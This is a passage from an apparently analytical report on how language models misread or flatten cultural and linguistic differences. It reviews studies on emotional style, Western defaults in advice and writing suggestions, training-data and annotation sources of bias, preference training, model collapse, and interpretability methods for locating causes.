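The English text also leaned somewhat towards the American preference for excitement. Excited words made up 35% of the excited and calm words in English but only 19% in Chinese, so English raised the share of excited words as well as the combined total. The ratings show this shift less clearly because calm was already near the top of the scale. With English prompts, ERNIE gave calm states the maximum score in all 100 runs.

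The rise in excited words came almost entirely from ERNIE. GPT-4o averaged only 0.06 per description across the two languages, so ERNIE must have gone from less than one in Chinese to about three in English. If its English descriptions were also longer, the extra length alone could have raised both counts. The result is good evidence against the simplest version of Western bias, but it only weakly supports a general rule about English prompts.

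The developer's country also did not predict the emotional style of the text. ERNIE used more excited language than GPT-4o, the opposite of what the human studies would suggest. The companies' image generators followed the human pattern: in scenes of success, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 depicted more excitement and Baidu's iRAG-1.0 depicted more calm. An auditor who ran only the image task would have concluded that each model reflected its developer's culture.

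Another way to look for an American default is to leave culture out of the prompt and see which country the output most resembles. Chang, Qu and Li (2026) did this with Google's Gemini 3 Flash in *Metaphors We Compute By*. They asked it to complete sentences such as "Death is like..." with metaphors for death, time, success, family and freedom. Each prompt either asked for a metaphor associated with the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil, or named no country. Twenty runs of each prompt produced 600 metaphors, all in English.

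To compare them, the team used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings should have lists that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two lists a and b measures this:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, and |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers used one minus the result as a distance, and asked whether the metaphors with no country named were closer to the American ones than to those for each of the other countries.

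There were 20 comparisons, one for each combination of a concept and a non-American country. The metaphors generated without naming a country were significantly closer to the American ones in six, significantly closer to the other country's in two, and about equally close to both in 12. For death, the American metaphors were closer than the Chinese, Indian and Brazilian ones. For family, there was no significant difference. The paper concludes that the default often leans Western, but in these results it does so for some concepts and has no clear national character for others.

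### Too little variety

A model's output can also be narrower than what people would write, whether or not it leans towards America. Wu and Piper (2026) studied this in *Lessons Without Borders?* using the morals that readers draw from stories. They used software to translate plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a country with a different main language, into all 14 languages. Three people read each of the resulting 196 texts and each wrote a moral, for a total of 588 morals. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the same task while playing a native speaker from the relevant country.

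The morals GPT-4o and Gemini wrote for stories were closer, by cosine similarity, to a typical person's moral than two people's morals were to each other. But the models' morals varied much less across languages than people's did. For a story from Egypt, GPT-4o wrote in both Arabic and Czech that it takes courage to seek truth and freedom. Two people's morals for the same story had less in common, although they also scored as similar. One reader wrote in Italian that passions give life meaning, and another wrote in Dutch that the search for meaning does not follow a straight line.

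Wu and Piper interpret this as a loss of cultural diversity, but most of the variation among people was not cultural. Texts by two people writing in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and sharing a language raised this by only 0.011, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Because people mostly differed as individuals, a single model will probably vary less than they do even if it adapts perfectly to each culture.

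A fairer test would collect several morals from the model in each language and measure how much more alike they are within a language than between languages. The auditor could then compare that gap with the human gap of 0.011. Variety alone is a poor target, since two of the smaller models wrote more varied morals than people did, but those morals matched people's less closely.

Readers may not object to uniform answers. In a follow-up survey with more than 2,100 choices between pairs of morals, people generally preferred GPT-4o's morals to ones written by people. When both morals came from people, readers slightly preferred the one from their own culture. A company that tested only which answers its users liked would therefore have little reason to notice how similar the answers were across languages.

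Wu and Piper suspect that the models' morals appeal to people because they state widely shared values more openly. They had GPT-4o and Gemini check every moral for ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and power. GPT-4o found none of the ten in 36% of the human morals and 3% of the models' morals. Gemini identified values much more readily, and its figures were 5% and 0.1%. Both found at least one value more often in the models' morals, but they had helped to write those morals and may recognise values more easily in their own style.

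Telling a model to write for a particular culture can make the output even narrower. In the metaphor audit, Chang and colleagues found that 17 of the 20 metaphors for death in India used the same image, in which a clay pot breaks and the air inside rejoins the sky. The image comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy. Most of the Chinese metaphors for death described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. Both images are authentic, but a novelist who used the model to write several Indian characters might find that they all used the same metaphor for death.

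This narrowness extended beyond Asian cultures. The average distance between metaphors for the same concept was 0.139 for the United States and 0.140 for both India and China, compared with 0.206 when the prompt named no country. Asking for something "culturally grounded" probably encouraged the model to pick a well-known emblem, even though the prompt also told it to avoid clichés. Chang and colleagues did not ask people in these countries for metaphors, so it isn't clear how varied the answers should have been.

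### Advice and suggestions that carry American habits

In *AI's Fluency in Other Languages Hides a Western Worldview*, the anthropologist Gareth Barkin describes a friend in Indonesia who asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, about a family dispute. The chatbot answered in perfect Indonesian, advising him to put his own preferences first, speak directly, and consider cutting off relatives who did not respect his boundaries. Barkin, who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years, thinks this advice suits American ideas of independence better than Indonesian family life, where consensus and harmony tend to matter more.

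He then questioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in both languages, and published the research in the *International Review of Modern Sociology* as *Epistemological Persistence in Multilingual AI*. One set of questions concerned "malu", which dictionaries translate as shame or embarrassment. Indonesians may feel malu when they speak out of turn in front of elders, or when a relative's behaviour reflects badly on the household. The feeling shows that a person is aware of their place among others, and people cultivate it.

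The three models mentioned the social side of malu when Barkin asked them to define it, but they did not apply this knowledge when he used the word in describing a situation. They all treated malu as a private feeling and, according to the University of Puget Sound, where Barkin teaches, gave advice on how to overcome it.

Questions about education produced a similar result. The Indonesian word "pendidikan" is strongly associated with ethical discipline, but the answers centred on personal development, critical thinking and jobs.

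Barkin's article doesn't count answers or name the chatbot versions, so it shows that this happens but not how often. It also relies on his judgement of what suits Indonesians, some of whom might tell a friend to set firm boundaries, especially if a relative was abusive. To measure the bias, a researcher could collect advice on the same disputes from a range of Indonesians and see whether the chatbots recommend confrontation more often than they do. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) uses a design that could help. It turns 55 questions from the World Values Survey, which people in many countries have answered, into requests for advice.

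If people accept a model's suggestions, their own writing can take on its patterns. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this in an experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Each participant wrote four texts in English of at least 50 words. Three were about a favourite food, a favourite celebrity and a favourite festival, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions from GPT-4o, which appeared in grey as they typed. The rest wrote without help, to show how each group writes naturally.

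The first food that GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. It adapted once a writer had typed something Indian. People who had suggestions finished about a third faster, and the texts became more alike:

- The average cosine similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them.
- A simple program that guessed the writer's country from the text was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them.
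- On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing the larger group would have scored about 55%.

The emails are the most striking result because they contain few names of foods or festivals that would reveal the writer's cultural background. The suggestions must therefore have changed how people phrased an ordinary request.

Some of this convergence would happen with any shared assistant, because the same model, GPT-4o, wrote much of the text in both groups (53% in the Indian group and 42% in the American group). To measure how far each group moved towards the other, the researchers compared each group's assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones. With suggestions, Indians moved 0.22 standard deviations towards the Americans' natural style, while Americans moved 0.12 towards the Indians'.

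This supports the claim that the pull was mainly towards American writing, but the difference is modest, and some of it could be because Indians accepted more suggestions. The significance tests also overstate the evidence, because they treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent when they all came from 118 people.

Cultural detail can disappear when people write with suggestions. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, still mentioned the lamps but ended with gifts, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth", which would fit Christmas equally well. An unassisted writer wrote about biryani made in the Malabar style with nutmeg, while an assisted one praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices".

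There was less evidence that the suggestions changed what people said they liked. Three Indian participants with suggestions chose sushi and none without them did, but the share who wrote about Christmas was almost the same without suggestions (3 of 24) as with them (5 of 36). Thirteen of 24 chose an Indian public figure without suggestions and 16 of 36 did with them, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

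### Local manners or worse service

Barkin objects that chatbots adapt too little to Indonesian, while Anthropic is concerned that Claude may vary too much between Hindi and Russian. Both concerns can be valid, because a model can change its manner to suit each language and still give the same American advice in all of them.

The case for letting tone vary across languages is that communities have different standards for what sounds warm or cold. Criticism that seems brisk and useful in one language may be insulting in another, so a model that used the same tone everywhere would apply one community's manners to all. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's answers in two languages can also disagree purely because the languages define a concept differently. For example, an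 answer about malu should not have to match an answer about embarrassment.

The case against adapting responses to "local norms" is that it can become an excuse for a worse product. In Anthropic's study, English speakers got the most caution and depth, and were among those who got the most rigor. Arabic speakers got the most deference and brevity. Nobody has shown that Arabic speakers want less explanation or fewer warnings. Anthropic says that Claude may be closer to its intended behaviour in some languages than in others, which would leave some communities with poorer service.

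Other differences are plainly poorer service. In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a position paper that reviews 207 studies, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues report that harmful output rises from 1% in English to 35% in languages such as Hausa and Javanese, and that instruction-following drops by 20 percentage points. Hausa speakers' customs could not justify either gap. But these figures concern safety and competence, so they do not show that a warm tone is also a fault.

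The business plan offers a way to tell the two apart. Suppose that experts agree the plan has five serious faults. The auditor counts how many of them each reply mentions, then asks entrepreneurs who speak the language to read the reply and list the faults they now see in the plan. The Hindi reply is warmer than the Russian one in all three of these invented outcomes:

| | Faults in the reply | Faults the reader lists | Interpretation |
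|---|---|---|---|
| Russian reply | 4 | 4 | For comparison |
| Hindi reply, outcome A | 4 | 4 | Different manners, equal service |
| Hindi reply, outcome B | 4 | 2 | Too gentle for its readers |
| Hindi reply, outcome C | 2 | 2 | The model left out criticism |

Hindi-speaking readers are needed because counting the faults a reply mentions can mislead in both directions. They may hear a serious objection in a remark that seems mild to an outsider, so a reply that seems evasive in translation may be clear to them. They may also miss an objection surrounded by praise.

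People's preferences between the replies would not settle the matter, because entrepreneurs may well prefer a flattering reply and then lose money on the plan. Preferences are better evidence about tone, once the auditor has established that both replies make the same faults in the plan clear.

This test works for requests that involve facts shared across cultures, such as whether the plan runs out of cash in March or whether a dose of medicine is dangerous. It works less well for the Indonesian family dispute, where good advice may itself depend on the culture. The auditor then has to compare the model's advice with the range of advice that Indonesians give, which may be wide. A model that always recommended harmony would fit the stereotype of Indonesia and could fail someone who had good reason to leave.

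## Finding the cause in training data, labels and feedback

When a model mistakes a polite refusal for a promise, or replies too warmly in Hindi, the cause may be the text it was trained on, wrong labels, the preferences of the people who rated its answers, or the output of earlier models. The auditor needs to know which, because the repairs differ. For example, new raters won't help much if the model was trained on very little ordinary Hindi conversation.

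The clearest way to test whether something in training causes a bias is to train two models that differ only in that respect. This is expensive, and for a commercial model only the developer can do it. Researchers have mostly compared finished models, or common words with rare ones, so they have found many associations but have shown few of them to be causal.

### English and translated text on the web

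Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to its statistics for 2024 and 2025, a little over 40% of pages were in English and about 0.2% were in Hindi, although Hindi has roughly 600 million speakers. Developers filter and reweight this material and rarely publish the final mix, so these figures describe the available text better than they describe any current model's training data.

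Some of the text in smaller languages is also translated English. Brian Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, examined billions of web sentences for which software had found a translation. About 57% of them existed in three or more languages, and their poor quality suggested that machines had translated most of them. Because the collection left out every sentence without a translation, the figure is not a share of the whole web, although journalists often report it as one.

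Adding more text in a language may not add more of its speakers' everyday usage. People mostly decline invitations in speech or private messages, while the public web is full of news, product pages and translations. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 Hindi replies to invitations that use a phrase like "try karungi" ("I'll try"), and 600 of them are refusals. Next-token training pushes the model's predicted probability of a refusal towards 60%. Ten times as much text of the same kind would only make that estimate more stable. If 1,000 replies translated from English are added that use the same phrase, and only 100 of them are refusals, the share falls to 700 in 2,000, or 35%. Doubling the Hindi text has then made the model more likely to treat the phrase as a sign that the guest will come.

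A model might learn to use context to distinguish translated replies from native ones, which would limit the damage. No published study seems to have counted such uses in a real training corpus, so this part of the explanation is still conjecture.

There is better evidence that English affects how models phrase other languages. In French one plays "of the cello" ("Je joue du violoncelle"), and "Je joue le violoncelle" is a literal copy of the English. Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *I play of the cello*, built 5,583 sentence pairs of this kind in seven languages and checked which version 39 models found more probable. They scored each sentence S with

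SLOR(S) = [log p(S) − log p_uni(S)] / |S|

where p(S) is the model's probability for the sentence, p_uni(S) is the probability based only on how common each word is, and |S| is the length. The subtraction matters because a wrong sentence can be made of commoner words. Suppose the native version has a log probability of −18 and a word-frequency figure of −40, and the copied version has −17 and −38. With five tokens each, the copied version is more probable, but the native one has the higher SLOR, 4.4 against 4.2.

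Models preferred the wrong version much less often in English than in the other languages. In a separate comparison in Japanese, they rejected phrasing copied from English less reliably than phrasing copied from five other languages. Larger models did little better than small ones. Instruction tuning also made little difference, which suggests this preference mostly comes from pretraining. Models trained with more emphasis on a language other than English favoured native phrasing more strongly in that language.

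The size of the English advantage is less certain. The team favored phrasings that a small multilingual model often got wrong in the other languages, which may have made English look better by comparison and may also have affected the Japanese result. Nakai and colleagues did not separate the effect of translated training text from that of English itself. They also tested grammar, and a model could write grammatically perfect French while misreading a French refusal.

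### Ambiguous words in Arabic

The share of English in the training data explains only some errors, and others come from the structure of the other language. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, followed up an earlier finding that models working in Arabic handle Western names and foods better than Arab ones. They collected 58,086 names of people, places, dishes and other things, each in Arabic and English, inserted them into the same sentences, and had the model pick out the name. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model.

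| | Arab items, in Arabic | Western items, in Arabic | Arab items, in English | Western items, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 81% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Women's names | 63% | 77% | 100% | 99% |
| Sports clubs | 69% | 79% | 93% | 96% |
| Food | 84% | 85% | 96% | 98% |
| Drinks | 83% | 78% | 99% | 98% |

The gap nearly disappears when the same sentences are in English, and it reverses for drinks. A simple preference for the West would not predict this pattern.

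Scarcity alone does not explain the models' errors on Arab names. Accuracy rose with frequency among very rare names, was highest for names that appeared roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times in a public web corpus, and fell sharply for those that appeared more than a million times. Many of these most frequent names are also ordinary words. "Makloube", for example, is a rice dish, but the same Arabic word also means "flipped". Lasagna, the Western dish in the matching sentence, has no second meaning in Arabic.

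Naous and Xu then separated the most frequent Arab place names by whether a dictionary listed other meanings for them. Even models with about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% on names with other meanings, while most models came close to 90% on the rest. Models had similar trouble with names that resemble common words in Persian or Urdu, which also use Arabic script. English probably also makes the task easier because it marks names with capital letters, which Arabic doesn't have.

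Tokenization seems to make the problem worse. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually gives a very common string its own token. The dish and the adjective then enter the network as the same token, and the model can only tell them apart from context. Accuracy was lowest for ambiguous names with one token. The problem was clearest in ARBERT, an older model trained only on Arabic, so too much English in the training data cannot explain it there.

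These are strong associations, but names with one token also tend to be frequent and ambiguous, so it is hard to tell how much tokenization adds. Training the same small model on the same text with two different tokenizers would settle this. Naous and Xu also did not test emotion or politeness. By analogy with their result, models may interpret "I'll try" according to its more frequent use even when the speaker intends the other, but nobody seems to have tested whether this is why models fail on indirect speech.

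How often something appears in training data also affects what models write. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, had OLMo-7B, a model whose training data is public, write about food and clothing in 110 cultures. The model produced more items it had memorised as belonging to a culture when that culture appeared often in the data, and produced none for some that appeared rarely. It also named extremely common items whatever the culture. This helps explain generic output, though Li and colleagues limit their findings to this one model's data.

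To isolate the effect of pretraining on a misreading, a researcher could further train three copies of one small open model on equal amounts of different Hindi text: private-style conversation written by Hindi speakers, native news, and translations from English. In-group annotators would label a test set of refusals, banter and irony. If only the copy trained on conversation improved, the kind of text would matter more than the quantity. Extra Persian training did not teach Dorna taarof, which is some evidence for this, but that comparison did not vary the kind of Persian text.

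### How a classifier learns its annotators' mistakes

Labels can introduce a misreading even when the text is fine. Emotion classifiers learn directly from labels, and chatbots can also learn from them because developers have rewritten many labelled datasets as examples for instruction tuning.

Take a group of friendly messages that look alike to a classifier, and suppose annotators mislabel a share q of them as angry. The classifier outputs a probability p of anger, and training lowers its average error on these messages:

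L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The classifier's training loss is lowest when the probability it gives to anger equals the share of annotators' labels that say anger. If annotators labelled a random 30% of messages as angry when none were, the classifier learns to output 0.3 for them, and a program that reports anger only above 0.5 will get them all right. If they mislabelled 70%, the classifier outputs 0.7 and the program reports anger for every message. Scattered labelling mistakes can therefore disappear from the program's reports, but a mistake that most annotators share can grow from 70% of the labels to 100% of the reports.

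An ordinary test will not detect this if the same annotators labelled the test set. Suppose the set has 900 plain messages, which both annotators and models get right, and 100 pieces of banter, 70 of which the annotators mislabelled as angry.

| | Score on the annotators' labels | Score on in-group labels | Banter read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the annotators' labels | 97% | 90% | 0 of 100 |
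| Model that understands banter | 93% | 100% | 100 of 100 |

The faulty classifier scores four points higher on this test, so a developer who used the test to choose between the two would release the wrong one. Collecting more labels from the same annotators would only make that choice seem more reliable. The same risk applies to anyone who both trains and tests on GoEmotions, whose errors include friendly swearing labelled as annoyance.

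Researchers have measured most of this chain for offensive language. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that annotators were more likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive, and that classifiers trained on such labels repeated the pattern. When the researchers told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, fewer called it offensive. The words stayed the same, so the change must have come from how people read them.

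The same design would work for anger or irony. In-group and out-group annotators label the same texts. The researcher trains one copy of a classifier on each group's labels and tests both on new labels from other in-group annotators. Any difference in false positives must come from the labels, apart from small random differences between training runs, which repeating the training a few times would reveal.

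### How a mild preference becomes a general style

Preference training could turn raters' tastes into habits even if no rater misreads anything. Developers often start by training a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r, so that the scores predict which of two answers a rater would choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If raters pick the warmer of two otherwise equal replies 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score the warmer reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its starting behaviour. In theory, training that fully optimises this objective multiplies the odds of the warmer reply by exp(0.41/β), which is about 58 for a typical β of 0.1. A model that began by choosing the warmer reply half the time would end up choosing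 it 98% of the time, compared with 60% for the raters.

Training usually stops well short of this limit, but the calculation shows why a slight preference for warmth, directness or positivity can produce a very uniform style. It doesn't show whether English-speaking raters' preferences carry over into models' Hindi responses. Bhattacharyya and colleagues blamed preference training for models' excessive warmth, as did Hu and colleagues, but neither group tested the idea. Anthropic has not established why Claude differs between languages.

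Michael Ryan, William Held and Diyi Yang (2024) made the first broad measurement in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. They compared open models before and after alignment, their term for the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Alignment improved models' understanding of conversations in American English more than in Indian or Nigerian English, which widened the gap between dialects. It also improved performance in several languages other than English, which is evidence that it doesn't simply make models worse for everyone outside America. The models are now old. Because alignment here includes instruction tuning, raters' preferences may explain only part of the change.

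In a later study, *Rejected Dialects*, Joel Mire and colleagues (2025) gave reward models matching texts in African American and mainstream American English. On average, the models were four percentage points less accurate at predicting human preferences when the texts were in African American English. They also tended to score those texts lower, and favoured mainstream replies even when the user had written in African American English. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to avoid the dialect. It might also learn less about what the dialect's speakers mean, though this is a guess.

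Raters may not be the only source of a reward model's biases. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian et al., 2026) found that it inherits biases from that model. Reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words about agency, such as achievement and independence, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about love and connection. The difference remained when both were trained on the same preference data. An auditor who finds a cultural bias in a reward model therefore can't assume that the raters caused it.

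### Tracing a Russian claim about raters

In August 2026, the Russian magazine Profile ran a story by Bogdan Gertsen, *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ* ("Russian scientists have studied AI's cultural code"). According to its summary, research showed that models absorb the values of the people who train them, especially during alignment, and that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT reproduce the Russian context more accurately because they are aligned in Russia.

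The summary does not name the study. The most likely source is *Культурный код искусственного интеллекта* ("The cultural code of artificial intelligence"), a 2025 report from the SKOLKOVO School of Management in Moscow by Alexander Didenko, Alexander Balakir and colleagues. It has nearly the same title and makes several of the same claims, including that the language of a question affects the answer more than the choice of model. Profile must have used at least one other source, since its figure of 92% for Russians' trust in AI does not appear in the report.

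The report's claims about alignment are much more cautious than the story's. Its researchers write only that they believe cultural preferences enter the model when human raters choose between answers. They did not test a model before and after that stage or vary the raters.

One study gave six models a standard questionnaire on cultural values in five languages, asking each question 50 times. When asked whether they were happy, the models gave similar answers in English, but much happier ones in Italian than in German or Chinese. This fits poorly with the idea that raters give each model one fixed set of values, but does not refute it, because developers may use different raters for each language and the translated questions may differ in tone.

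In a second experiment, the models chose between two ways of acting in everyday situations. The Russian models were less competitive and less accepting of hierarchy than the average American or Chinese model. The SKOLKOVO researchers compare part of this profile to Scandinavia, which would be unexpected if the models faithfully reproduced Russian values. However, the Russian models, unlike the others, answered some questions as strong individualists and others as strong collectivists, and the researchers link this to a survey that found a similar division among Russians. Training data could produce that pattern as easily as raters could.

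Seredkina, Seletkova and Mikhailovsky (2026), in *Large Language Models as Political Actors*, conclude instead that Russian and American chatbots share a Western way of thinking despite some ideological differences. Their evidence is also thin. They gave four chatbots a 62-statement political test twice, and DeepSeek changed 15 answers between rounds and ChatGPT changed 12. They did not separate the stages of training either.

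*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same SKOLKOVO laboratory, gave twenty models a test of cultural values. Scores could move by more than 20% of the scale when the role, topic, language or other conditions changed, but the order of the models stayed largely the same. Switching to Russian might therefore shift every model's score and still leave the same model looking most traditional. Each model's place in that order must come from something in its training, but comparing finished models cannot show which stage is responsible.

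Models' answers to such questionnaires may also have little relation to what they write. Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which the median correlation between models' answers to a values questionnaire and the values in their free-text responses to situations was only 0.04.

To test the claim about raters, a developer could give Indian and American raters the same pairs of answers, train one copy of a model on each group's choices, and leave a third copy without preference training. The test should cover how each copy interprets messages as well as the style of its answers, because a copy that writes more warmly may still interpret the guest's reply as a refusal. Raters should also say which answer people in their community would prefer, since their own preferences may be unusual. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) describes a dataset that uses a similar method,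 in which people answer the same value questions once for themselves and once for most people in their culture.

### When model output becomes training data

Developers train new models partly on text, translations and labels that older models produced, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because the material is on the web. The new model then learns from a misreading in that output as if it showed how people write, and a wrong emotion label from a model has the same effect as a wrong label from a person.

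Less common uses of a phrase can fade from generated text even when no one misreads a single message. Suppose a phrase is banter 20% of the time and hostile 80%, and a model has learned these proportions exactly. Developers often generate text at a sampling temperature T below 1, which makes likely outputs likelier by raising the odds to the power 1/T. At T = 0.7, banter falls to 12% of the phrase's uses in the generated text. A second model trained only on that text and sampled the same way produces banter 6% of the time, and a third trained on the second's output produces it 2% of the time.

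Experiments confirm that language models lose variety when they are trained on the output of earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each of several successors on the previous model's output. Later models produced more of the text the first model was likely to produce and lost rarer material, and eventually some of their output was nonsense. Yanzhu Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning over repeated rounds of such training and found that variety declined, especially in creative tasks such as story writing.

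These experiments replaced most or all of the human text in each round, which is harsher than normal practice. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data, the damage was much smaller. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models stopped getting steadily worse if synthetic text was added to the human text instead of replacing it. Total collapse therefore seems unlikely for a large developer that keeps its older data. But a model's average performance could stay stable while it loses a custom that appears in only a few hundred conversations, and none of these experiments tracked irony, ritual politeness or a minority dialect.

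Languages with little human text online are probably more exposed, since a given amount of synthetic text makes up a larger share of the total. The synthetic text may also carry English habits. Nakai and colleagues cite a 2025 study, also by Guo and colleagues, which found that models overuse English-like vocabulary and sentence structure when writing in other languages. If developers train on that writing, the next model will learn those habits as normal French or Japanese. Text written by people who accept a model's suggestions adds to the problem and is harder to filter out, because it is partly their own.

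A researcher could measure the risk by starting with Hindi conversations in which native speakers have marked every polite refusal, then training three series of models. In the first series, each model would learn only from conversations written by the previous model. In the second, it would learn from those plus the original conversations, and in the third, from the originals plus new human conversations. After each round, native speakers would count how many refusals the model still writes and how many it still understands. The two counts could differ because a model may stop writing polite refusals before it stops recognising them.

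## Finding the cause inside the model

If a model predicts that the Hindi-speaking guest will come, it may not have learned that "try karungi" can be a refusal, or it may have learned this but not used it. Both faults produce the same answer, so an auditor has to examine the network's intermediate computations to tell them apart. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download, but with Claude or ChatGPT it requires access from the developer.

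A network processes text in layers, usually a few dozen. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them. The layer updates these numbers and passes them to the next. Researchers look for internal features, patterns in these numbers that correspond to a recognisable concept, such as refusal or anger.

### Probing, ablation and steering

Suppose Hindi speakers have sorted 1,000 replies to invitations into refusals and acceptances. A researcher runs each reply through the model, records the activations h at one layer, and trains a small separate classifier on them, called a probe:

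P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. If the probe sorts new replies well, that layer holds information that separates refusals from acceptances. But the probe may rely on another difference, such as refusals being longer, and the model's later layers may not use the information anyway. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) also point out in their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, that finding information in a layer doesn't explain how the model uses it.

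Ablation removes the concept and checks whether the answer changes. The researcher can take the average activations for refusals, subtract the average for acceptances, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction v. Removing it from the activations gives

h′ = h − (h · v)v

With only two activations, h = (2, 5) and v = (0.6, 0.8), h · v is 5.2. Subtracting 5.2v from h gives h′ = (−1.12, 0.84), which has no component along v. The researcher does this subtraction on refusals that the model reads correctly. If the model then predicts that the guests who refused will come, its correct answers depended on the direction v.

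Steering adds the concept instead:

h′ = h + γv

where γ sets the strength. This is the one to try on the guest whom the model misread. If its answer flips to "she isn't coming", the later layers can act on a refusal signal, and the trouble is that the message produced too little of it.

Only ablation and steering provide evidence of cause, because they change something inside the model while the message stays the same. Probing changes nothing, so it can only find a correlation, but it is still worth doing first. If no probe can separate the misread refusals from acceptances at any layer, the model probably lacks the information to tell them apart, and more Hindi conversation in training might help. If a probe separates them easily, the model has that information but is failing to use it.

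Interventions can mislead too. An ablation may have no effect because the network carries the same information somewhere else. Steering shows that a direction can change the answer, but the model may not normally rely on it. And any large enough disturbance will change some answers, so researchers need to compare their direction with random ones. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), a November study of two Qwen2.5 models, steering along a direction for valence changed the models' judgements of sentiment, but less than the most disruptive random direction did. Only a cleaned-up version of the valence direction had a larger effect than every random one.

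### Stereotypes that can be read but may not drive the answer

The most thorough comparison of these techniques across languages concerns stereotypes rather than emotion. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, September 2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. In one item, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab by phone, and the grandson struggles with the app. When asked who was uncomfortable with the phone, Llama correctly chose the grandson in English, Spanish and Turkish, but the grandfather in Dutch.

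The researchers trained probes to tell texts that ended with the stereotyped answer from texts that ended with the correct one. The probes did best around the middle of the network or somewhat later, with an average F1 of 0.85 to 0.90. To find where this information affects the answer, the team used attribution patching, which estimates what would happen if activations from one version of a text replaced those from another:

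effect at a layer ≈ (gradient of m) · (a_clean − a_corrupted)

Here m is the model's margin in favour of the correct answer, the gradient measures how sensitive m is to each activation, and the two a's are the activations for the two versions. The estimated effect was largest at the final layer in all three models. The gap between the layer where probes did best and the layer with the most influence was 36% to 53% of the network's depth.

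I would not put much weight on that gap, because the final layer's activations determine the answer almost directly, so nearly any information should have its largest estimated effect there. The probes also had an easier task than it seems, because the stereotyped answer always contradicts the evidence in these texts, and a probe could succeed by detecting that contradiction.

A single neuron (one of the network's small computing units) often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a combination of many features, ideally with one concept each. Tumurchuluun and colleagues picked features that responded differently to stereotyped answers than to other answers. Of the 139 Llama features that had a published description, 123 matched the social category, such as age or disability, that the team had used to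 find them.

But switching these features off one at a time did not reliably reduce bias on a separate test. For disability, it increased bias on average with one set of Llama features and reduced it with a set of Gemma features. In that Llama set, 9.6% of the statistical tests found a significant reduction, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance at the usual threshold. In the other three sets, the share was between 1.8% and 4.3%, and the lowest was for a different autoencoder trained on the same Llama model. Only 6% to 18% of the features had similar effects across languages.

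So the models contained readable information about stereotypes, but much of it seems to have had little consistent influence on their answers. If emotion works the same way, an auditor who finds a clear "anger" feature active during friendly banter has not yet found the cause of the misreading.

### Neurons for bias and for culture

Choosing the right neurons matters a great deal. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) compares two ways of choosing them in three models, using English, Chinese, German and Filipino. The first picks neurons that are active mainly for one type of biased text. The second raises each neuron's activity from zero to its normal level in small steps and estimates how much this widens the gap between the stereotyped answer and the alternative. The table shows what happened when the researchers switched off the chosen neurons.

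| Model | Fall in bias, neurons chosen by activity | Fall in bias, neurons chosen by effect | General accuracy before and after (chosen by effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 85% | 53% → 43% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1% | 22% | 57% → 53% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5% | 26% | 41% → 39% |

Neurons that merely respond to biased text had much less to do with biased answers, which is the difference between reading and cause again.

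Llama's 85% is probably flattering. The correct answer in this test is always "unknown", and the bias score is

s = (1 − accuracy) × (2b − 1)

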